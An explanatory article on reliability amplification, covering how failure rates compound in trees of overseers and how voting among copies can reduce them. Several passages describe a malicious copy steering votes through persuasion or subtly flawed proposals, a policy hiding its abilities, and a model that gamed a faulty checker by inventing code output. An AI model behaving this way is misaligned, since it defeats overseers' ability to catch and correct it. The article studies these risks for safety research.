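# Reliability amplification: combining several fallible overseers by voting and cross-checking

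## Why a large tree of overseers fails more often than one overseer

Reliability amplification is a proposal for combining several copies of a fallible overseer into a group that fails less often than any one of them. An overseer is the person or model whose answers or judgments an AI system relies on, such as the person who rates a model's outputs during training. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what people want), proposed reliability amplification in October 2016 to fix a side effect of another of his ideas, which was to build a strong overseer by consulting a weak one many times. The more consultations go into an answer, the more likely it is that at least one of them went wrong.

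### Building a strong overseer out of weak ones

A machine-learning model needs a training signal, such as correct answers, demonstrations or scores. A program can supply the signal for Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives examples of work where neither is enough, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these things alone and can't judge well whether a machine has done them. Developers can instead use something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimizes hard for that measure may manipulate people into giving high ratings.

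Christiano gets around the difficulty by splitting the question into easier ones. In his example, the overseer doesn't know the answer to "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?" Someone therefore asks the overseer how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The overseer answers that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. So sugar is about six times as soluble, an answer the overseer could not give when asked directly.

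Each of the three easier questions is one *consultation*, meaning one question put to one *copy* of the overseer. A copy is a separate instance, which for a language model would be a separate sample. Christiano uses *capability amplification* to mean any procedure that combines many consultations of a weak overseer into a more capable one. The result can be slow and wasteful; he allows the procedure a whole day to improve on an overseer that answers in a second.

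The copies can split their questions too. The copy that has to find the figure for sugar might ask another copy what water temperature to assume, and a third to look up the figure at that temperature. If this continues, the consultations form a tree, with the original question at the top and questions simple enough for a copy to answer directly at the bottom. In January 2016 Christiano named the idealised version of this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The acronym contains itself, just as each overseer in the tree can consult another such tree. The tree makes progress only if the sub-questions get easier on the way down, because overseers who pass every question on unchanged create an endless chain in which nobody does any work.

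If each overseer asks ten sub-questions and the tree has ten levels, counting the top one, it contains 1,111,111,111 overseers. That is too many to run for every question, so Christiano pairs amplification with *distillation*, which means training one fast model to reproduce the answers of a slow group. Copies of the fast model then form a more capable group, and the next model is trained to reproduce that group's answers.

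Christiano and colleagues turned this cycle into a working training method called Iterated Amplification. An expert receives a question and picks a fixed number of sub-questions, the current model answers them, and the expert combines the results into a final answer. The model then trains on pairs of questions and final answers. At first the model answers at random, so the expert can handle only questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those simple answers, and the expert can then use it to answer slightly harder questions, which the model also learns. They write that, if all goes well, the model comes to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the expert.

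The experiments tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 and tracing where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the same shuffle. The model learned nearly as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of worked answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, described the idea as in its very early stages. These experiments are weak evidence about reliability because a hand-coded program stood in for the human expert, and such a program doesn't randomly fail on one question in a thousand. The model's own early mistakes did get corrected during training, which is mildly encouraging, but Christiano's concern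 in 2016 was an overseer with a small and persistent chance of failing.

### How small failure rates add up

The failure rate ε is the probability that a single copy fails when someone consults it. Depending on the use, a failure can be a simple mistake, but Christiano mostly had in mind a worse kind, in which the copy stops trying to help. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an urge to watch the world burn.

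One copy does its job with probability 1 − ε. If the errors are independent, so that one copy's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, then all of N copies do their jobs with probability (1 − ε) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them fails is what remains:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

If each consultation fails independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one failure in N consultations is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1% and ten consultations, this is 9.6%, nearly ten times the chance that a single consultation fails. Multiplying ε by N gives a good approximation while Nε is well below 1. For larger Nε, the product overestimates the chance, which can't exceed 1. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure across a million consultations is about 63%.

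Repeated rounds of capability amplification make failure much more likely. Suppose each round uses ten consultations per answer, and distillation yields a model that fails exactly as often as the group it imitates. If the original overseer fails once in a million consultations, the copies consulted in the second round fail about once in 100,000, and those in the third round about once in 10,000.

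| Rounds of amplification | Original consultations behind one answer | Chance that at least one failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Christiano pointed out in 2016 that after several rounds the failure probability could quickly approach 1, even if it started out exponentially small. Starting with a better overseer only delays this. Making the first overseer ten times more reliable, which might be very hard, delays it by exactly one round.

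The calculation counts the whole tree as failed if any answer in it is bad. This worst-case assumption is too harsh for ordinary mistakes. For example, if a copy reported 300 grams of salt instead of 360, sugar would still be ahead. If only one bad answer in ten does any damage further up the tree, the effective failure rate is ε/10, which is worth only one extra row in the table.

It would help much more if overseers at every level caught bad answers from below and had them redone. A mistake near the bottom would then have to get past every overseer above it. With ten sub-questions per overseer, the break-even point is catching 90% of bad answers. If overseers catch 95%, the chance that one of them lets a bad answer through is about half the chance that any given sub-answer is bad, and the failure rate at the top stays below 2ε however deep the tree grows. If they catch only 80%, it is about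 twice that chance, and the failure rate roughly doubles with each level. So a careful enough group could in principle avoid the failure rates in the table. But these figures treat bad answers as blunders that are equally easy to spot at every level. A copy that has turned against the project would pick the answer most likely to get past the overseer above it, and for that kind of failure the harsh assumption looks much more reasonable.

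The table applies when the fast model learns by imitation, because a model that faithfully copies the group also copies its mistakes. Under reinforcement learning, the model instead adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score from the overseer. Christiano notes that if the overseer fails 1% of the time, the reward shifts by only 0.01, and a well-trained model should still avoid anything the overseer strongly dislikes. He regards this as reliability amplification that needs no extra mechanism. That no longer holds if imperfect training leaves the model with a small chance of a bad decision, because later rounds of amplification will multiply that chance like any other.

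### Chance failures, shared failures and three kinds of amplification

Christiano argues that designing a form of capability amplification that never loses reliability is strictly harder than reliability amplification, so he splits the problem in two. Capability amplification lets the overseer answer harder questions but may make it less reliable. *Reliability amplification* then combines copies of the overseer so that the group is less likely to fail than one copy. In his scheme, several copies answer the same question and vote. In his bad-day example, the aim is to combine overseers that each want to cause destruction on one day in a million into a group that wants to do so on one day in a billion.

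Whether extra copies help depends on why a copy fails. Suppose the copy that looks up the figure for salt misreads the handbook and adds a zero, giving 3.6 kilograms. The figure for salt is now higher than the figure for sugar, so the final answer is wrong. This is a *chance failure*, because another copy with the same question would probably have read the page correctly. But if the handbook itself contains the extra zero, every copy that consults it reports 3.6 kilograms, and thirty copies all give the same wrong answer. This is a *shared failure*, in which a common cause makes most copies fail together.

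Voting works only if the copies fail independently, which is also why the large trees in the table fail so often. If all the copies failed on the same days and worked on all the others, a tree of a million consultations would fail no more often than a single copy, one day in a million, but consulting more copies on a bad day would be useless. When failures are independent, a big tree nearly always contains one somewhere, but the other copies asked that question are probably working and can outvote the one that failed.

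Christiano defined a separate problem for shared failures, *security amplification*, which is how to combine copies of an overseer so that inputs that make it fail become harder to find. These inputs include tricks, threats and arguments that are more persuasive than they should be, and an attacker may search for them. He expects a solution to capability amplification to solve this too, because it is harder to get a carefully built argument to an overseer who sees only small pieces of a question. He thinks reliability amplification probably needs a completely different mechanism.

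## The three-agent voting proposal

Christiano's mechanism is a vote among three copies of the overseer. He calls the copies agents because they may choose actions as well as answer questions. If a single agent fails 1% of the time, a group of three might fail 0.03% of the time or still fail 1%, depending almost entirely on what the two good agents do when the third is bad.

### The formal problem

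A policy specifies an agent's response to every input it might receive. Christiano calls a policy benign if its behaviour is acceptable on every input. He describes an unreliable agent as a probability distribution over policies, A, that lies within a small distance ε of a benign distribution. The problem is to use copies of A to build another distribution, A⁺, that lies within distance δ of a benign one, where δ is much smaller than ε and A⁺ is about as capable as A. Without the capability requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a policy that answers "I don't know" to everything is benign.

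Distance here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If A produces a malicious policy 1% of the time and the benign distribution never does, the distance between them is at least 1%. Christiano also gives a simpler description, in which a policy drawn at random is benign with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. The two descriptions match because, when A is within ε of a benign distribution, at least 1 − ε of A's probability overlaps with that distribution. The rest could be anything, and treating it as adversarial assumes the worst case.

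The draw picks a whole policy before anyone asks a question, so a good agent is good on every question and a bad one may be bad on all of them, like the person on his one bad day in a million. A reader of the essay noticed that this setup leaves out questions that would make almost any copy fail. Whoever builds A⁺ may use any number of agents and any other resources, but A⁺ must respond within some time limit, such as a day.

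### Sampling, talking and voting

Christiano starts with a single decision, since sequences of decisions bring further difficulties. The procedure is short:

1. Draw three agents separately from A.
2. Let them talk for a while, and then have each propose an action.
3. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve as many of the proposals as it likes.
4. Take the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if several tie.

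If all three agents are good, every proposal is acceptable, so the outcome is too. If two or three are bad, Christiano treats the decision as lost, since two bad agents can approve each other's proposals and outvote the good one. With ε at 1%, about 3 groups in 10,000 have two or more bad agents. About 294 in 10,000 have exactly one, roughly a hundred times as many, so a scheme that can handle one bad agent removes nearly all of the risk.

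Suppose the lone bad agent approves only its own proposal. What happens next depends on how the two good agents fill in their ballots:

| How the two good agents vote | Approvals for the two good proposals | Approvals for the bad proposal | Chance that the bad proposal wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each approves both good proposals | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each approves only its own | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
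| One approves everything, the other approves both good proposals | 2 and 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Both approve everything | 2 and 2 | 3 | 1 |

Generous voting is the worst policy in the table, because the good agents approve the bad agent's proposals but it doesn't approve theirs. If the good agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, they do better to approve only their own, which amounts to picking at random. Christiano hopes that good agents can recognise each other or good actions at least somewhat better than chance. Any non-negligible advantage lowers the failure rate a little, and repeating the procedure might lower it a lot.

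The conversation before the vote is supposed to help with this recognition, but it also gives the bad agent a chance to persuade the others. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested groups of language-model agents that each saw only part of the evidence and had to recover a fact by discussing it. Making one agent a deceiver shifted the other agents' votes in all three models tested, by differing amounts. Even without a deceiver, 99 of 360 runs ended with no majority for the truth, mostly because the group reached no consensus. The task is harder than Christiano's in one respect, because the deceiver may hold evidence that nobody else has. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that two honest agents will always shut out a dishonest third.

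Debate among models can do harm even when none of them is trying to deceive. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate among language models with a control in which each model reflected alone for the same number of rounds. On questions with known answers, debate was slightly more accurate than a majority vote on the models' initial answers. But it made unanimous wrong answers, which no vote can correct, 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than solitary reflection did. The study also examined cases where a model changed its answer, asking for its choice before it had written any reasons. In one model, this early choice matched the eventual answer 65.4% of the time in debate, against 22.3% in reflection. This suggests that the model was following the others more than weighing their arguments.

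### The failure rate of the group

Let q be the chance that a lone bad agent's proposal wins. The group's failure rate is then

P(group fails) = 3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

The first term covers groups with one bad agent and two good ones. Any of the three agents can be the bad one, so such a group has probability 3ε(1 − ε)², and the bad proposal then wins with probability q. The second term covers two bad agents and one good one, and the third covers three bad agents. Neither of these terms includes q because the formula counts every such group as a failure.

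If the good agents can't do better than a random choice, q is 1/3 and the formula simplifies to ε + ε² − ε³, which is slightly worse than using one agent. A random choice among the three would fail with probability ε, but two bad agents always win a vote, whereas a random choice would still pick the good agent a third of the time. If the good agents always prevent a lone bad agent from winning, q is 0 and the formula becomes 3ε² − 2ε³, or roughly 3ε². A failure rate of 1% then falls to about 0.03%.

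Repeating the procedure can lower the failure rate further. Each group of three is treated as a single agent, and three such groups hold the same vote, which takes nine agents in all. A third round brings the total to 27, and r rounds take 3^r agents. Christiano mentions repeating the procedure but doesn't calculate how many agents it would take. The figures below come from applying the formula repeatedly, starting at ε = 1% and stopping once the failure rate is below one in a million.

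| Chance q that a lone bad agent wins | Failure rate after one round | Rounds needed | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 2 | 9 |
| 1/30 | 0.13% | 5 | 243 |
| 1/6 | 0.52% | 14 | 4,782,969 |
| 1/3 | 1.01% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

A value of 1/6 isn't especially pessimistic, since it results if the good agents recognise each other's proposals in half of the votes and approve only their own in the other half. Each round then roughly halves the failure rate and triples the number of agents. With q at 0, each round roughly squares the failure rate, so two rounds are enough. Christiano is therefore right that any real advantage over chance can in principle drive the failure rate down, but a small advantage may be useless in practice.

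The proposal would require more consultations than the table suggests. Each agent has to both make a proposal and vote, and if that takes two consultations, each round multiplies the total by six. Two rounds then need 36 consultations and fourteen rounds need 78 billion, not counting any conversation. The table also assumes that q stays the same from round to round, which is probably optimistic. A bad proposal that wins the first round has already got past the good agents there, so it is likely to be more convincing than the average bad proposal and may be harder for the good agents in the next round to spot.

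### When the bad agent is smarter

Total variation distance limits how often A produces a bad policy. It places no limit on what the bad policy can do. Christiano imagines a distribution that yields a friendly human with probability 1 − ε and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε. In a discussion between two humans and a superintelligence, he expects the superintelligence to have far too much influence on the result, even when it is wrong. He therefore assumes that all the agents have roughly balanced abilities, and thinks that any scheme would probably need this. It is one reason why he says the problem would turn out to be impossible if someone formalised it exactly as stated. (Another is that good agents may be unable to agree on one of many acceptable answers.)

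A bad agent that is much smarter than the good ones can do damage even if its own proposal never wins. Suppose the two good agents approve each other's proposals and reject the bad agent's, so that each good proposal has two approvals. The bad agent can then decide which one wins by approving it. If it is no smarter than the good agents, they can compensate by favouring the better of the two actions. But if one proposal has a flaw so subtle that only the bad agent notices it, the bad agent will pick that proposal, and the good agents won't know to oppose it.

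In the simplest case, the damage from this is limited. If each of the two good proposals independently has a 1% chance of such a hidden flaw, a coin toss between them picks a flawed one 1% of the time. A bad agent that sees the flaws can pick a flawed proposal whenever there is at least one, which is 1.99% of the time. So choosing between two finished proposals can at most double the risk from hidden flaws, and only in the roughly 3% of groups that contain a bad agent. The conversation beforehand is the larger danger, because a much smarter agent could use it to talk the good agents into proposing flawed actions, and nothing in the voting rule limits how often that works.

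Copies of one model should have similar abilities, and a person is no more capable on a bad day than on any other. The assumption of similar ability is harder to defend if a policy can hide its abilities until it has a reason to use them.

### Less time to think

When engineers run a computation three times, it takes three times as much computation, but each run is as good as before. Christiano's agents also have to argue about the proposals and criticise each other's choices within the same time limit, so each has less time to think about its own action. He wasn't sure that anything could make up for the lost thinking time.

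Later experiments with language models give some idea of the loss. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups the same number of tokens (fragments of text) for reasoning before they answered. On questions that require linking several facts, the single agents matched or beat the groups. Part of their explanation is that an agent relying on another's message can learn only what the message contains about the question, so each hand-over may lose information.

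*PACE* (2026) reports their results by budget. With 100 thinking tokens, debate scored 0.077 higher on average, but that budget cut off both systems' reasoning partway through. At 500 tokens debate was 0.012 behind, and from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens it was 0.023 to 0.035 behind. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) analyzes the same trade-off theoretically, counting the text agents read from their peers against their reasoning budget.

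These experiments support Christiano's expectation that arguing reduces capability, but they don't show how much it improves reliability. They measured ordinary accuracy on systems that differ from his voting proposal, not how often a rare malicious agent controls the outcome. Losing two or three percentage points would be a small sacrifice if arguing prevented most catastrophic failures.

### Trading capability for reliability

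Voting therefore costs some capability, just as capability amplification costs reliability. Christiano's plan needs the two together to come out ahead on both counts.

He argues that they would if voting lowered the failure rate from ε to o(ε), which becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks. A perfect vote meets this condition because it lowers the rate to 3ε². Suppose that three rounds of capability amplification recover the capability lost in one vote. With ten consultations per round, they multiply a small failure rate by about 1,000, whatever its starting value. But the vote reduces the failure rate by a larger factor when ε is smaller. If the rate starts at one in a million, a perfect vote lowers it to three in a trillion, and the three rounds raise it to three in a billion. If it starts at 1%, the vote lowers it to 0.03%, and the three rounds raise it to about 26%. The break-even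 point in this example is a failure rate of about one in 3,000, below which both capability and reliability improve.

Christiano regards 3ε² as close to the best case, in which two good agents always reach the right consensus. He thinks it more likely that they will sometimes fail to, so that the vote only divides the failure rate by some constant. In the formula above, any fixed q greater than zero has this effect, since for small ε the group's failure rate is about 3qε. The plan then depends on a comparison of rates:

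Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

One round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′. One round of reliability amplification subtracts Δ from capability and divides the failure rate by R. Because changes in the failure rate multiply, it takes log R′ / log R rounds of reliability amplification to cancel the increase from one round of capability amplification. Each of these rounds lowers capability by Δ, so there is a net gain only if Δ′ is greater than Δ × (log R′ / log R).

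With ten consultations a round, R′ is about 10. If q is 1/6, R is about 2, so cancelling one round of capability amplification takes about 3.3 rounds of voting, and Δ′ must be more than 3.3 times Δ. If q is 1/30, R is about 10, and Δ′ only has to exceed Δ. Christiano doesn't give values for Δ and Δ′ or a scale for measuring them, so nobody can check the condition from his essay alone. He also requires the combined procedure to be efficient enough to supply rewards during training. He calls the condition quite plausible but far from certain.

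The reliability of the initial human and of the learning procedure also limits how low the failure rate can go. If training a fast model to imitate the group introduces a failure in one case out of 1,000, the new model fails at least about that often, however well the group voted. In the example above, ε would then never fall to the one in 3,000 at which the argument starts to work.

Christiano added the vote to ALBA, his 2016 scheme for training an aligned system by repeated amplification. The code holds the vote just before it builds the question-answering tree. He reported that this moved one problem from his list of things that would fail to his list of things that needed improvement. The project's GitHub description (*alba*, by paulfchristiano) calls the system theoretical and warns of "deal-breaking problems" that would leave a powerful AI unaligned. The code uses stand-ins for the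 powerful learning algorithms the system would need. It specifies the proposal precisely but does not measure q.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less help

Christiano's remark that reinforcement learning already contains some reliability amplification depends on averaging rewards. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the overseer fails on any action with probability ε and may then give any reward. An action that deserves a reward of r earns, on average, between (1 − ε)r and (1 − ε)r + ε. If ε is 1%, failures can change which of two actions earns more on average only if the rewards they deserve differ by about 0.01 or less.

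The averaging works only if each judgment comes from a fresh draw of the overseer. If one overseer judged the whole training run, there would be a 1% chance that every reward was bad. The failure rate also has to be low for each action the learner might try, because an action that always makes the overseer fail can earn full reward even if the overseer rarely fails on average.

Experiments on training with faulty automatic checkers support this. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

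Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums with decimals and planted faults in an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing the sums properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Models did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start of training, so a low average failure rate does not by itself justify Christiano's figure of 0.01.

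## How many independent copies are needed

Most of the uncertainty in Christiano's vote comes from q, the chance that a lone bad agent gets its proposal through. When a question has only two possible answers, one of them right, such as whether a plan is safe, all copies that answer correctly agree. One bad copy among three is then always outvoted, so q is 0. If the copies also fail independently, a short calculation gives the number needed for any level of reliability.

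Assuming there is only one possible wrong answer is pessimistic in one respect, because every copy that fails then votes for it. With many possible wrong answers, the failing copies would often split their votes.

### The majority formula

With q at 0, a group of three is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which adds up the cases where two or all three copies fail. The same counting works for any odd number of copies n:

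P(majority wrong) = sum of C(n, j) × ε^j × (1 − ε)^(n − j), for j from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here j is the number of copies that fail, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of n. With five copies and ε at 1%, the largest term is the one for three failures. There are ten ways to choose the three copies, each with probability 0.01³ × 0.99², which gives 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ in total. Four or five failures add less than 1% to this.

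| Copies | ε = 1% | ε = 20% | ε = 40% | ε = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.4% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3% | 29.0% | 71.0% |
| 9 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0% | 26.7% | 73.3% |

If each copy's error rate ε is 1%, every extra pair of copies makes a wrong majority about 30 times less likely. At 40% an extra pair hardly helps, and at 60% it makes a wrong majority more likely.

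### Why the threshold is one half

To see why, suppose an odd number of copies have voted and two more join them. The new votes can change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote and both go against it. The earlier votes then cancel out except for one, which is wrong with probability ε. Given such a lead, the new votes correct a wrong result with probability ε(1 − ε)² and overturn a right one with probability (1 − ε)ε². Corrections are therefore (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as new errors, which is 99 to 1 when ε is 1% but 2 to 3 when ε is 60%.

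Condorcet published the general result, now known as the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority vote of a larger group is always more reliable, and its error tends to zero as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, a larger group is less reliable and its error tends to 1. If each voter is right exactly half the time, the size of the group makes no difference. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) points out that 13 voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority more than 99% of the time.

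Even if ε averages 1%, it might exceed one half on a few misleading questions. On those questions, adding copies makes a wrong verdict more likely. If someone knew that the copies were usually wrong about a particular yes-or-no question, they could reverse the verdict, but nobody has identified these questions.

The copies don't have to be equally good. Grofman and colleagues report a more general theorem, in which the majority of a very large group is almost certainly right if the members' average accuracy is above one half. In a small group, one bad member can still greatly raise the failure rate. If one of three copies is always wrong and the other two each fail 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time, twice as often as a single good copy. If one of nine copies is always wrong and the others each fail 1% of the time, the majority fails about seven times in ten million.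 That is still rare, but about 56 times as often as with nine good copies.

Philosophers disagree about how much to conclude from the theorem. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but they attribute the conclusion that huge groups are infallible to unjustified premises. That seems right for overseers too. It is reasonable to use the formula to estimate the gain from going from one copy to nine, but the figure for 101 copies depends mostly on how literally one takes the assumption of independence.

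The majority's error rate falls roughly exponentially with the number of copies. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, uses a standard inequality to show that it is at most e^(−2n(½ − ε)²). For nine copies with ε at 1%, this bound is about 1.3%, a million times the true figure, so it is a poor guide for copies that are already reliable. It is more useful for weak copies, because it shows how quickly the number needed rises as ε approaches one half. By this bound, keeping the majority's error rate at or below 1% takes about 230 copies when ε is 40% and about 920 when it is 45%, because halving the distance between ε and one half quadruples the number required.

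Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, applies the same inequality to a randomized checker that is wrong at most a third of the time. The majority vote of N independent runs is then wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 249 runs are enough to bring the error below one in a million. The one-third limit has to hold for every input, not just on average, so this result assumes that there are no misleading questions. Lu notes that a learned judge needs a separate argument to justify this assumption, and that repeated agreement doesn't provide one.

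### A million questions

With seven copies per question and ε at 1%, the majority is wrong on about one question in three million. Over a million questions, the chance of at least one wrong majority is about 29%. Using nine copies per question lowers that chance to 1.2%.

The number of copies grows much more slowly than the number of questions:

| Questions | Copies per question | Chance of at least one wrong majority |
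|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 13 | 1.6% |

The number of copies needed per question grows logarithmically, with each thousandfold increase in the number of questions adding only four copies. This is because the error falls exponentially as copies are added, and N questions need an error per question of about 1/N of the total risk allowed. The ten-level tree described earlier contains about 1.1 billion overseers. If 13 independent copies answered each yes-or-no question in such a tree, the chance of any wrong majority would be about 1.8%. This would require 13 times as many consultations, but without voting the tree would almost certainly contain an error.

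*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) uses noisy decision trees to study whether every large computation needs this logarithmic factor. A noisy decision tree is a procedure that asks one simple question at a time and chooses the next based on the answers so far. Each answer is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, independently of the others. The obvious remedy is to ask every question several times and take the majority answer. If the procedure would need d questions without errors, and Q is the acceptable chance of a wrong final result, repeating each question about log(d/Q) times is enough, up to a constant factor.

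Some problems require many repeated questions, however cleverly the procedure chooses them. One is parity, the problem of finding whether a list of N bits has an even number of 1s, where a single misread bit changes the answer. Feige and colleagues proved that parity takes on the order of N log(N/Q) questions, where Q is the allowed probability of a wrong final answer. Evans and Pippenger (1996), in *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees*, showed that N log N growth also holds on average over inputs, so the difficulty isn't confined to a few hard lists.

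Finding out whether the list contains any 1s takes fewer questions, about N log(1/Q), so the number of questions per bit stays the same as the list gets longer. Roughly speaking, the procedure can recheck the few bits that looked like 1s and discard the false alarms. If the list contains a single real 1, the risk of missing it depends on how reliably the procedure read that bit, not on how many other bits there are.

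Feige and colleagues illustrate the saving with a knockout tournament to find the best of N teams. Each pair of teams plays one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on, and the team that wins the majority advances. Because half the teams drop out each round, the tournament takes fewer than 3N games. Suppose the best team wins any single game with probability 99%. Its risk of being knocked out is 1% in the first round, 0.03% in the second and 0.001% in the third, so it fails to win the tournament only about 1.03% of the time, however many teams enter. If a single game decided every match, the best of a million teams would have to win 20 games in a row and would fail about 18% of the time.

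An overseer's work probably includes problems of both kinds. Checking whether any step in a long plan is dangerous resembles searching for a 1, while a calculation that a single error would ruin is closer to parity. When the kind of problem is unknown, the safe assumption is that the logarithmic factor applies.

### Groups within groups

On a question with two answers, Christiano's repeated vote, with three groups of three, uses nine copies less effectively than a flat vote, in which all nine vote together. Each group of three is wrong with probability 2.98 × 10⁻⁴, and applying the formula again gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the majority of the three majorities. The flat vote is wrong with probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, about 22 times less often.

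The groups do worse because four failures can be enough to defeat them. If two copies fail in one group and two in another, both groups return the wrong verdict and outvote the third. In a flat vote, the five good copies would have won. There are 27 ways for four failures to fall like this. There are also 27 ways in which nesting helps, when five copies fail but three of them are together in one group and the other two are in separate groups. Subtracting these cases gives the exact difference between the two error rates:

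P(nested vote wrong) − P(flat vote wrong) = 27 ε⁴ (1 − ε)⁴ (1 − 2ε)

The difference is positive whenever ε is below one half, because any given set of four failures is then more likely than any given set of five. Above one half it is negative, so nesting makes a wrong verdict less likely than a flat vote does. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) proves the same for any number of levels. It also shows that, for a fixed number of voters and levels, accuracy is lowest when the groups at every level are the same size, at least in large electorates. Christiano's repeated groups of three have this structure. With 27 copies in three levels, eight badly placed failures are enough for a wrong verdict and the error is 2.1 × 10⁻¹³, whereas a flat vote needs 14 failures and has an error of 1.8 × 10⁻²¹.

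*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) gives error rates of 3.02% for a nested vote and 1.96% for a flat one, with nine voters who are each wrong 20% of the time. If each group reports how many votes each answer received instead of just its verdict, the top level can add the counts and get exactly the same result as the flat vote. It still receives only three messages instead of nine.

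Keeping the groups separate can make sense. Christiano's agents have to read and criticise one another's proposals, which is much more practical with three agents than with 27. Böttcher and Kernell found that nested votes often do better than flat ones when some voters abstain and the groups differ in both ability and turnout. A group of able voters who often abstain has little influence on a flat vote, but nesting still gives the group its full weight. Neither reason seems strong for copies of one model answering the same yes-or-no question.

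### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

A flat vote of nine also usually consults more copies than it needs. If the first five agree, the other four can't change the result. Asking copies one at a time until one answer leads the other by k votes can end the vote even earlier. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to correct errors in a very long sequence of language-model answers.

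The mathematics is that of the gambler's ruin, an old problem about two players who each start with k coins and bet one coin at a time until one of them is broke. Here the right answer wins a coin with probability 1 − ε and the wrong answer wins one with probability ε. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and reverse every vote in it. The reversed sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − ε)/ε)^k, since it has k more failures and k fewer successes. Every way of winning has such a mirror image, so the same factor gives the overall odds:

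P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^k)

The average number of votes also has a simple formula. Each vote moves the lead towards the right answer by 1 − 2ε on average. The right answer nearly always finishes k votes ahead, so reaching that point takes about k/(1 − 2ε) votes. With ε at 1%, the figures are:

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong verdict | Average votes | Chance of at least one wrong verdict in a million |
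|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.04 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.06 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.08 | 1.0% |

A lead of four is slightly more reliable than a flat vote of nine and uses fewer than half as many consultations. If the flat vote stops as soon as five copies agree, it takes about 5.05 votes on average, and the saving falls to about a fifth. The saving is larger when the copies are less reliable. With ε at 10%, a flat vote needs 31 copies to bring the error below one in 100 million, or about 18 votes on average if it stops early. A lead of nine achieves this in about 11 votes on average.

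The rule saves votes because a verdict's reliability depends on the lead, not the proportion of votes. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 − ε)/ε, and each vote against divides them by the same factor, so opposing votes cancel. *What is special about the proportion?* (List, 2003) gives the example of a jury that votes 10 to 2. Its verdict is exactly as reliable as that of a thousand jurors who split 504 to 496, because both have a margin of eight.

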